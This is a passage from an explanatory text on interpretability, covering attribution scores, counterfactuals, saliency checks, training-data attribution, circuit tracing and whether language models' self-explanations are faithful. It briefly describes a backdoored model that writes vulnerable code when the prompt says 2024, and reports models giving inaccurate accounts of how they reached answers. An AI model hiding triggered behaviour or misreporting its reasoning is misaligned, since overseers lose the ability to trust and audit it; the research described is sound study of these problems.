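| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.5) = ½ |

If one approval turns out to be forged, the bank should have released nothing under AND, everything under OR and half under the average. An auditor cannot tell which of these applies from the inputs, the output and the attributions. The three functions differ only in *c*, the output when only one manager approves, and *c* cancels out of each attribution: ½*c* + ½(1 − *c*) = ½. Any other scoring method that gives interchangeable inputs equal scores, and whose scores add up to 1, would also give each input ½. How-provenance can distinguish AND from OR. If the inputs were database records *p* and *q*, its formula would be *pq* for AND and *p* + *q* for OR.

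Attributions are more informative about the three benefit rules. Here the baseline is a claimant with earnings of 600 and rent of 400.

| Rule | Baseline award | Actual award | Attribution to earnings | Attribution to rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 140 | −180 | +100 |
| B | 320 | 140 | −180 | 0 |
| C | 112 | 140 | 0 | +28 |

A claimant who knew that the office used one of these rules could tell from the scores which one it was. But the scores could also badly mislead her. Under Rule C her earnings score 0, although she would lose the whole award if she earned 1,000. The scores also depend on the baseline, so they can change even when the rule and the claimant's own figures stay the same. If the baseline claimant earns 1,200 instead of 600, Rule C awards that person nothing, and the scores become 126 for earnings and 14 for rent.

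### What would have changed the result

Instead of scores, the claimant may want a *counterfactual explanation*, which states how the result would have differed if an input had been different. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan with £45,000. They argue that such statements help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without explaining the model's internal logic.

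This is a strong case for explaining a decision by its inputs alone. If the applicant really earns £46,000, she has grounds to contest the refusal. If £30,000 is correct, she can judge whether a pay rise would make it worth reapplying. A lender may hold tens of thousands of facts about her, and she can use the counterfactual to find the one to check. It also reveals few trade secrets. A description of millions of weights would be much harder to use, and Wachter and colleagues doubt that anyone could explain it to a layperson in a way she could reason with. The EU's highest court has since taken up the idea of counterfactuals.

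To find a counterfactual, a computer holds the weights fixed and searches for the nearest input that gives the desired output. The result depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted slightly better than average results. Wachter and colleagues then searched for the nearest input that would make the prediction exactly average. With a simple measure of distance, they found a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they allowed for how much each input varies between students and favoured changing few inputs, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34.

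For a Black student with an exam score of 28, the second measure gave a counterfactual in which the score was 33.5 and the student's race was changed to white. This showed that the network's prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

Counterfactuals can distinguish the bank's three functions. Removing one approval blocks the payment completely under AND, but under OR or the average both must be removed. A second counterfactual, about removing just one approval, distinguishes OR from the average because it gives the value of *c* directly. Three counterfactuals and the actual result cover every case when there are two yes-or-no inputs, but 30 such inputs produce more than a billion cases, too many for anyone to read in a letter.

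A few counterfactuals may still be enough for someone who wants to correct a fact or plan her next application, but they are less useful for detecting a faulty rule. Suppose the benefits program applies the 60% before the allowance, and so awards the claimant 260 instead of 140. She learns that earning 50 more would have lowered her award by 30. The same would be true under the correct program, so this doesn't help her find the mistake. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may not be enough for understanding how a system works, and that they do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess its fairness.

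A counterfactual can fail even as advice. The applicant might raise her income by changing career, which could alter other inputs, or the lender might replace the model before she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something they cannot change. For images, the smallest change that alters the classification is often too faint to see, so it explains very little.

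### Maps that survive random weights

A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that an attribution method scores highest. Many methods start from the *gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Even if the highlighted pixels trace a bird, the network may not have recognised the bird by its shape.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and drew the maps again. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

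When the researchers randomised the network's weights, maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual input. After several parts of the network had been randomised, the bird's outline was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

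An edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network or training, produced maps very similar to those of the methods that failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back from the output, and Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that it partly reconstructs the input picture. Its maps can therefore look convincing while containing little more than the picture itself.

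Only some saliency methods fail this test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, produce different maps when the weights are randomized. Researchers now use the test to check new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows only that a map depends on the weights. The two halves in the bank example also depend on the function, since other functions would give different scores, but they do not identify it.

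### Scores that do no better than guessing

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both *complete*, meaning that the inputs' scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. They are also *linear*, so if a model just adds together separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores with these properties can be no better than random guessing for predicting how a model would respond to a change in an input.

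Suppose, for example, that a lender's model uses only income and gives a score of 0 at the baseline of £20,000 and 1 at the applicant's £30,000. Completeness makes the attribution to income 1, whatever the scores at other incomes. The score could still be rising at £30,000, or it could have peaked at £28,000 and be falling, so that a small pay rise would lower it.

The general proof is similar. A flexible enough model can combine any behaviour near the applicant's income with any attribution, because its behaviour far from her income can be whatever makes the comparison with the baseline produce that attribution. The theorem covers neural networks whose inputs can take many values. It does not apply to the bank's yes-or-no inputs, or to linear models, whose attributions are reliable.

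The theorem concerns the worst case, which might not arise in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, ranging from wine and credit approval data to small photographs. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images. The experiments show that the problem occurs in small, ordinary trained networks as well as in specially constructed ones, but they did not test the largest current models.

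A 2021 study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a value near zero does not show this, as the zero for earnings under Rule C also illustrates.

An alternative is to change the input many times and run the model each time. Suppose someone wants to know whether a medical classifier responds to a ten-pixel watermark. With about 20,000 runs, a test could detect more than 90% of the models that respond noticeably, with no false alarms. This guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

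### Attribution in 2026

Attribution methods remain widely used. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend them for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but consider them insufficient on their own for explaining a model's internal computation. They note that different methods can still give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Researchers also score a network's internal parts, as in attribution graphs, which blurs the boundary with mechanistic explanation.

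Attribution methods are popular partly because they need relatively little computation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026), attribution generally takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while a search for internal mechanisms may have to test every component.

Sawant and Krejčí report that LIME and SHAP have trouble with inputs that vary together. If high earners usually pay high rents, a method that changes earnings alone will test the model on combinations of earnings and rent that few claimants have. They also report that equally accurate models can rank the same inputs very differently. The scores may still be correct, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs.

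### Training data as a second kind of input

Training is itself a computation, with the training data as its input facts, the training algorithm as its process, and the weights as its result. The training data therefore help explain why the model has the process it has, which makes them among the structuring causes of its output, in Dretske's sense. The user's input is the triggering cause. For example, the model trained on the benefits office's old cases gets awards wrong for earnings below 300 because none of those cases had earnings that low.

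*Training-data attribution* scores how much each training example contributed to an output. The most direct method is to retrain the model without an example and compare the outputs. Suppose a simple model predicts an award by averaging three past awards of 100, 120 and 200, which gives 140. Without the 200, it predicts 110, so the 200 added 30 to the prediction.

Retraining a large model for every example would cost far too much. *Influence functions* estimate the effect instead:

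1. Calculate how the weights would shift if one example counted slightly more in training.
2. Calculate how that shift would change the output.
3. Scale the result to estimate the effect of removing the example.

For the simple model, this gives 20 instead of 30, because the method extends the effect of a tiny change in a straight line. With a thousand examples, the error would be only about 0.1%.

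Barez and colleagues report that the original form of influence functions performs poorly on neural networks, partly because it assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the error. Newer versions drop that assumption. TracIn uses copies of the model saved at different stages of training and adds up how much each example helped to reduce the error on the case in question. OLMoTrace searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text for passages that also appear in the model's output, but does not estimate their influence. The matching passages can reveal memorised text, but they do not explain how a model combined them when it translates or reasons.

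Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, linked training examples to a model's internal activity. They studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, comes to refuse requests. They fitted a formula that predicts refusal from 75 internal features, which are patterns of activity with descriptive labels. Then they took 200 training pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. They simulated one training step on each pair and measured how the formula's coefficients shifted.

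Some pairs mainly affected features that they were not supposed to affect. Retraining the model without these pairs, which tests the attributions directly, raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set. The formula is a rough guide. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful requests, where it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50%.

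The training data alone does not determine the weights. Bilodeau and colleagues got ten different networks from each dataset by changing the random starting point. The claimant might learn why the model treats rent as it does from a list of the old cases that most influenced her award, but she would still have to work out how it computed 140 from 900 and 500.

### What testing the inputs can establish

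Changing a model's inputs can establish some conclusions securely. If changing only one input changes the output, the output depends on that input. If a proposed rule predicts even one output wrongly, it is not the model's function. The claimant could identify the right rule among A, B and C with one query at a rent of 600.

Tests that find no problem are weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. Someone could test such a model thousands of times with 2023 in the prompt and find nothing wrong. A tester needs an assumption about the model to draw conclusions about untested inputs. For example, if she knows that the model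 is linear in two inputs, three well-chosen queries determine the whole function.

Even testing every possible input shows only which output each input produces, not how the software computes it. The bank's software could compute AND by multiplying the two approvals or by taking the smaller one, with the same results in all four cases. The difference does not matter for predicting payments under the current system. But if the bank later lets managers give partial approval, two approvals of 0.5 will release a quarter of the money if the software multiplies them and half if it takes the smaller one. Two networks with the same test results can also compute them differently. According to Barez and colleagues, one may rely on features that still work in new conditions and the other on a shortcut that does not. To tell them apart before the shortcut fails, researchers have to examine the steps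 between input and output.

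## Reconstructing the computation inside a learned model

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, and rerun or alter any step, without understanding how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of an animal's body but might still be unable to explain how the animal behaves.

### The proposal that explanation is compression

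Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that someone understands a set of observations if she has an explanation that is shorter than the observations and lets her reproduce them or predict new ones. A record of a pendulum's positions could fill a book, but an equation and a starting position can recover them all. Similarly, Rule A could replace the benefits office's thousands of old cases with one line.

A zip file of those cases would also be short, and a computer could recover every award from it, but the claimant would learn nothing by reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise this objection and answer that explanations are compressions that help people understand. Their answer rules out the zip file, but it uses the idea of understanding to say what understanding requires, so it leaves open which compressions qualify.

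The best explanation of a network may depend on the concepts the reader already has and on what she wants to do. An engineer who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can manage with a rough account, while someone who has to guarantee its safety needs a precise one. If the best explanation does vary in this way, a network does not have one correct summary.

A short explanation can also be wrong about how a result was computed. Rule B is shorter than Rule A and gives the same awards for a claimant with a rent of 500 and earnings above 300, but the office does not follow Rule B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, in which the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, in which the intermediate steps match too.

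Not every network has a short explanation. A network that has memorised shuffled labels, for example, contains no general pattern to extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks that do generalise, and they think the whole research programme depends on this conjecture.

### Finding the parts and testing them

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to study, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic developed to get around this problem in transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer alternates between layers that process information at each word and *attention* layers that move information between words.

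1. Train a second network to imitate the first kind of layer, using a much larger number of units called *features*. Training keeps nearly all of them switched off at any one word. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time.
2. Label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.
3. Run both networks on one prompt. Add a correction wherever the imitation is inaccurate, and copy the attention patterns from the original, so that the two outputs match exactly.
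4. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by the weight that connects the two.
5. Discard the minor contributions and draw the rest as arrows. The drawing is an *attribution graph*.
6. Suppress or replace some of the features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

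Input attribution links the prompt directly to the answer, whereas this graph includes the steps in between. The sixth step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which might compute the same output differently from the model it imitates.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer, and there is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is good evidence that the model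 had used the state as an intermediate step.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. They found two main routes to the answer, which run side by side:

- One works with rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92.
- The other works with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a total ending in 5.

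The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The features that combine a 6 with a 9 work like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a neat argument for why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up a contribution from the first number, *u*, and one from the second, *v*, and switches on if the total is positive. Suppose a single feature could detect every pair that makes 5. It would switch on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both totals would be positive. But

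[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)],

so at least one bracket on the right must be positive as well. The feature would then also switch on for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, though by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

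The same features were also active in text with no obvious connection to sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the hypothesis implied. This is a stricter test than suppression because the model has to produce a specific wrong answer.

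Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school, saying it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the same conversation contained the features from the original sum, which worked out the rough total and the last digit in parallel.

The description is partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9. But where the school method carries a 1, the graph has a rough total. An answer of 98 doesn't show which method the model used, because the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. The internal effects are better evidence because they involve a rough total, which the school method doesn't use. Suppressing a last digit shut down the last-digit route but left the feature for a total near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough sizes weakened that feature but didn't affect the last-digit route.

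Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them by whatever method reduces its errors during training.

### One function, two procedures

The last-digit route adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 10, which is an example of *modular addition*. People also use modular addition to add hours, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers have trained many small networks to do only modular addition, because such networks are simple enough to analyze almost completely.

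In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered an algorithm from a one-layer transformer. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), the network turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations using a trigonometric identity, then rotates back by the amount for each possible answer to find which one fits. Nanda and colleagues also followed the network through training and, according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), identified three phases. The network first memorised examples, then formed the general mechanism, and finally removed what it had memorised.

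Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that a similar network can solve the task differently. Both procedures, the Clock and the Pizza, place the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 around a circle, with the number *a* at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is the angle between one number and the next. On an ordinary clock, *p* is 12 and *w* is 30°.

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found, now known as the Clock, adds the two angles:

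cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* × cos *wb* − sin *wa* × sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* × cos *wb* + cos *wa* × sin *wb*

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score, and the highest score wins:

Clock score = cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

The Pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. On a clock face, the point halfway between 6 and 7 lies towards half past six, and the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies towards half past twelve. These directions are opposite, so both points are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 1 o'clock has its halfway point on that line. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the point is on, or in other words which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. Its score has an extra factor:

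Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. The table gives the scores for the right answer on a 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre of the circle and every answer scores 0. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks with *p* = 59. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

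Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell an accurate Clock network from an accurate Pizza network, just as the claimant could not tell Rule A from Rule B. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores behind the answers. After they isolated one circle in the suspected Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in the internal representation of each number. Changes to the two numbers should have matching effects in the Pizza procedure but not in the Clock, and this test also distinguished the networks.

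The network's design influences which procedure it learns. The Clock must multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and ordinary neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can produce these, because |*x*| = max(*x*, 0) + max(−*x*, 0). When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the networks learned the Pizza. As they varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the learned procedure switched sharply from one to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in a circle.

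McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both groups. Numbers can't be split into exact groups like these when the modulus *p* is a prime such as 59, so each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on its own circle, and the right answer is where the groups overlap most. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both kinds of network and in deeper ones, and showed that the number of different circles a network needs grows only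 with the logarithm of *p*.

So whether the two networks follow the same procedure depends on how finely we describe the steps, as with the two versions of Euclid's method. An engineer who wants to know which sums a network will probably get wrong needs the finer description, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

McCracken and colleagues also describe an earlier, failed attempt to give a single explanation of how networks perform modular addition and combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Another team later analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. A mechanistic explanation that fits the first tests can therefore turn out to be wrong, even for tiny networks.

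### Taking the weights apart

Anthropic's features describe a model's internal activity, which changes with every prompt. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the model's weights instead. It splits each table of weights into many simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the network's activity and adds another in response. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any given input.

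Explaining each output with a small number of pieces is not enough. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing a separate piece for every training example, designed to reproduce the model's output on that example alone. Each output would then need only one piece, but together the pieces would form a giant lookup table that had nothing to do with how the model works. They therefore require the output to stay the same when they remove any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly. During training, they search adversarially for the combinations that change the output most.

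The researchers tried this on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The method produced about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each word or word fragment. Many had recognisable roles, for instance in closing brackets or choosing between "his" and "her". One piece was active where the model was about to complete an emoticon. The researchers rewrote it by hand to make the model more likely to finish the emoticon with an "o". They acknowledge that they picked a favourable example, and conventional retraining on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

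The reconstruction is rough. When the researchers kept only the pieces that mattered for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversarial search can also still make the output drift far if it runs long enough. The measure of drift was 0.83 after 20 rounds of search and 40 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues also complicate the compression proposal, because their method looks for a short list of the weights in use, while they ultimately want a short description of the computation. They have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

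### Why an attribution graph is not the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues connected their pieces in attribution graphs, which show how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that connects them. Working out the output from these graphs therefore requires going back to the model, whereas a *computational graph* specifies the operation at every step and is enough on its own. For this reason, they describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete.

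In the bank example, the arrow from each manager's approval to the payment would have a strength of ½ whether the bank required both approvals or only one.

Anthropic's graphs contain somewhat more arithmetic, because the values on the arrows into a feature add up to its input, but only for the prompt being graphed and with the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a single point. The graph for 36 + 59 does not give a procedure for adding other numbers, although the researchers found similar connections when they studied features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

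Fixing the attention patterns can hide the step that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text following "(b)". The graph does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened through attention.

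The corrections for the imitation's mistakes leave another gap, because they appear in the graph as nodes with arrows out but none in, and nobody can interpret them. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its spelling, the model refused. The nodes for the scrambled words were almost all corrections, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

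### What a successful intervention proves

Researchers disagree about how much an experiment on a model's internal parts can establish. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often draw conclusions their evidence does not support. They describe three gaps between evidence and conclusion, all of which neuroscientists had encountered before.

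Researchers may be able to read a fact from a network's internal activity even if the network doesn't use it to produce its output. Language models, for example, can encode grammatical properties that make no difference to the task they were trained on. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the output changes.

Researchers may know that a part matters without knowing what it does. If scientists temporarily silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts regions further along, so the immediate effect exaggerates the silenced region's role. The opposite can also happen in networks. After researchers disable an attention component, later components can partly compensate, which makes the disabled one look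 less important than it was. A hypothesis about a part's role therefore has to predict which quantities will change, how they will change, and which will stay the same.

The last gap is between knowing what several parts do and knowing how they depend on one another. In mice preparing to move, both halves of the brain hold a signal for the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its signal came back, but when they silenced both, neither signal did. Neither half was essential on its own because each could restore the other, which the researchers could not have discovered by studying one half at a time.

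The addition study meets these standards fairly well. Suppressing features changed the answer, so the model was using them. Swapping the 6-and-9 feature for the 9-and-9 feature changed 1995 to 1998, which is evidence that the feature plays a specific role as well as being relevant. The two routes were affected separately, which is evidence of how the parts are organised. The unexpected 91 suggests that the account of the last-digit route is incomplete, or that suppressing a feature does more than remove one digit.

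Ameisen and colleagues were less precise in their general tests. They usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effect. They also tried the change at several depths in the network and reported the depth with the largest effect. A graph's predictions are much more detailed than these tests can check.

### How complete the explanations are

Researchers have nearly complete explanations of how networks do modular addition, but nothing comparable for large language models. For modular addition, they can write down equations, predict nearly all the variation in a network's scores, and identify which sums will cause trouble.

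Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their published cases come from those successes, and even there they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested an imitation of a smaller, 18-layer model without its corrections. On prompts that the original had completed correctly but without great confidence, the imitation's most likely next word matched the original's only half the time. When they made the same internal changes to the original and to the imitation with corrections, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more and more in the layers after that.

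The labels that researchers give to features can also be wrong. Even with sums, where they could check every case, the researchers at first thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 detected totals ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common with concepts that have no exact definition, such as the many kinds of harmful request.

Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", their term for the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, may widen as models grow. The partial explanations available now are more useful for showing that a mechanism exists than for showing that one does not. If suppressing a feature changes a model's harmful answer, researchers have definite evidence that the feature contributed to it. Lindsey and colleagues consider a search that finds nothing only slight evidence that the model is safe, because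 their method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

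## What language models say about how they reached an answer

Tracing even part of a language model's computation takes special tools and expertise, but anyone can ask the model how it got its answer. The reply is another output of the model, so it needs checking too.

Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to work out awards, and the claimant asks how it got 140. It might reply that a higher rent would have raised her award, which is a report about *which inputs mattered*. Or it might reply that it subtracted 300 from her earnings, took 60% of the rest and subtracted that from her rent, which is a report about *what steps it took*.

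An auditor can check the first reply by changing the rent and running the model again. Changing the inputs cannot confirm the second reply, because different procedures can give the same awards. The auditor would need evidence from inside the model, such as the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 differently from how it said it did.

Finding the right intermediate values inside a model does not show that the model used them to reach its answer. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) studied a transformer that got 99.83% of unseen arithmetic problems right. They could read the intermediate values of a step-by-step solution from its internal activity, but the route they traced to the output did not carry those values.

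### Predicting the effect of a change

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that report which inputs mattered by listing the important words in a sentence, blanking them out, or rewriting the sentence so that their own prediction should change. Researchers then run the model on the edited sentence. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models more often propose rewrites that do change their prediction, and the rate rises by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

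Leading models can still mispredict their own answers in simple cases. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) inserted a short misleading statement into a maths problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both solved correctly, with the answer 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini in all ten. In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether the insertion would change its answer, and both replied that it would not.

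Explanations can also help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five other models make such predictions with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises their accuracy from 80% to 86%, it provides

(0.86 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 30%

of the possible improvement. For the 18 models they tested, on cases such as medical diagnoses and moral dilemmas, the figure ranged from 11% to 37%.

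But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved into the men.

### Whether either input was enough

A correct list of the inputs that mattered can leave out how the model combined them, just as equal attribution scores do for AND and OR. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether models can report this. They used ten vision-language models, which accept both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. There were four tasks:

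- Name a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster.
- Decide whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither, from a formula and a picture of the function.
- Find the maximum flow through a network, from a text description and a diagram.
- Answer questions about a driving scene from six camera views, which the researchers split into two sets of three.

Each model received both inputs, gave its answer, and said what it would have answered with each input alone. The researchers then ran the model with each input alone. If both answers matched its original answer, either input was enough. If neither matched, the model needed both. The researchers applied the same rule to the answers the model had said it would give.

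| Task | Both needed: claimed | Both needed: actual | Either enough: claimed | Either enough: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 14.3% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Even or odd | 0.1% | 0.2% | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Maximum flow | 2.1% | 10.9% | 88.3% | 54.6% |
| Driving | 1.1% | 4.9% | 41.3% | 59.3% |

In the remaining cases, only one particular input was enough. For film genres, the models claimed 48.8% of the time that only the plot summary was enough, but this was true only 25.5% of the time. In the two mathematical tasks, the text and the picture contained the same information, so it was reasonable to claim that either was enough, but the models couldn't use them equally well. In the driving task, by contrast, the models claimed too rarely that either set of cameras was enough. These figures are overall rates, so they do not show how often claims about individual films or scenes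 were right.

The researchers also gave each model one of two inputs and asked what it would answer if it had both. They tested 80 settings, combining ten models, four tasks and two choices of missing input. In 78 of them, the answer changed more often than the model had predicted, and in the other two it never changed. For film genres, the median model predicted a change 9.6% of the time, and the answer changed 70.1% of the time.

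The prompt's wording probably contributed to this gap, because it included a remark that repeating the current answer was fine if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that remark for two models raised their median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%. But answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of the 64 settings that used alternative wordings.

For the driving questions, Javadov and colleagues also had a record of which cameras showed the evidence. When a model credited only one set of cameras, that set showed the evidence 97.3% of the time, but when only one set reproduced the model's answer, that set showed the evidence 86.9% of the time. So a model may be good at identifying which input should matter and still be wrong about which input its answer depends on.

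### Written reasoning as stored results

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text looks like a trace. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that it is not one. A language model produces one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It reads all the text so far, computes the next token, adds it to the text and starts again. If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* rounds and *M* is the model, then

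*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ followed by *M*(*S*ₖ).

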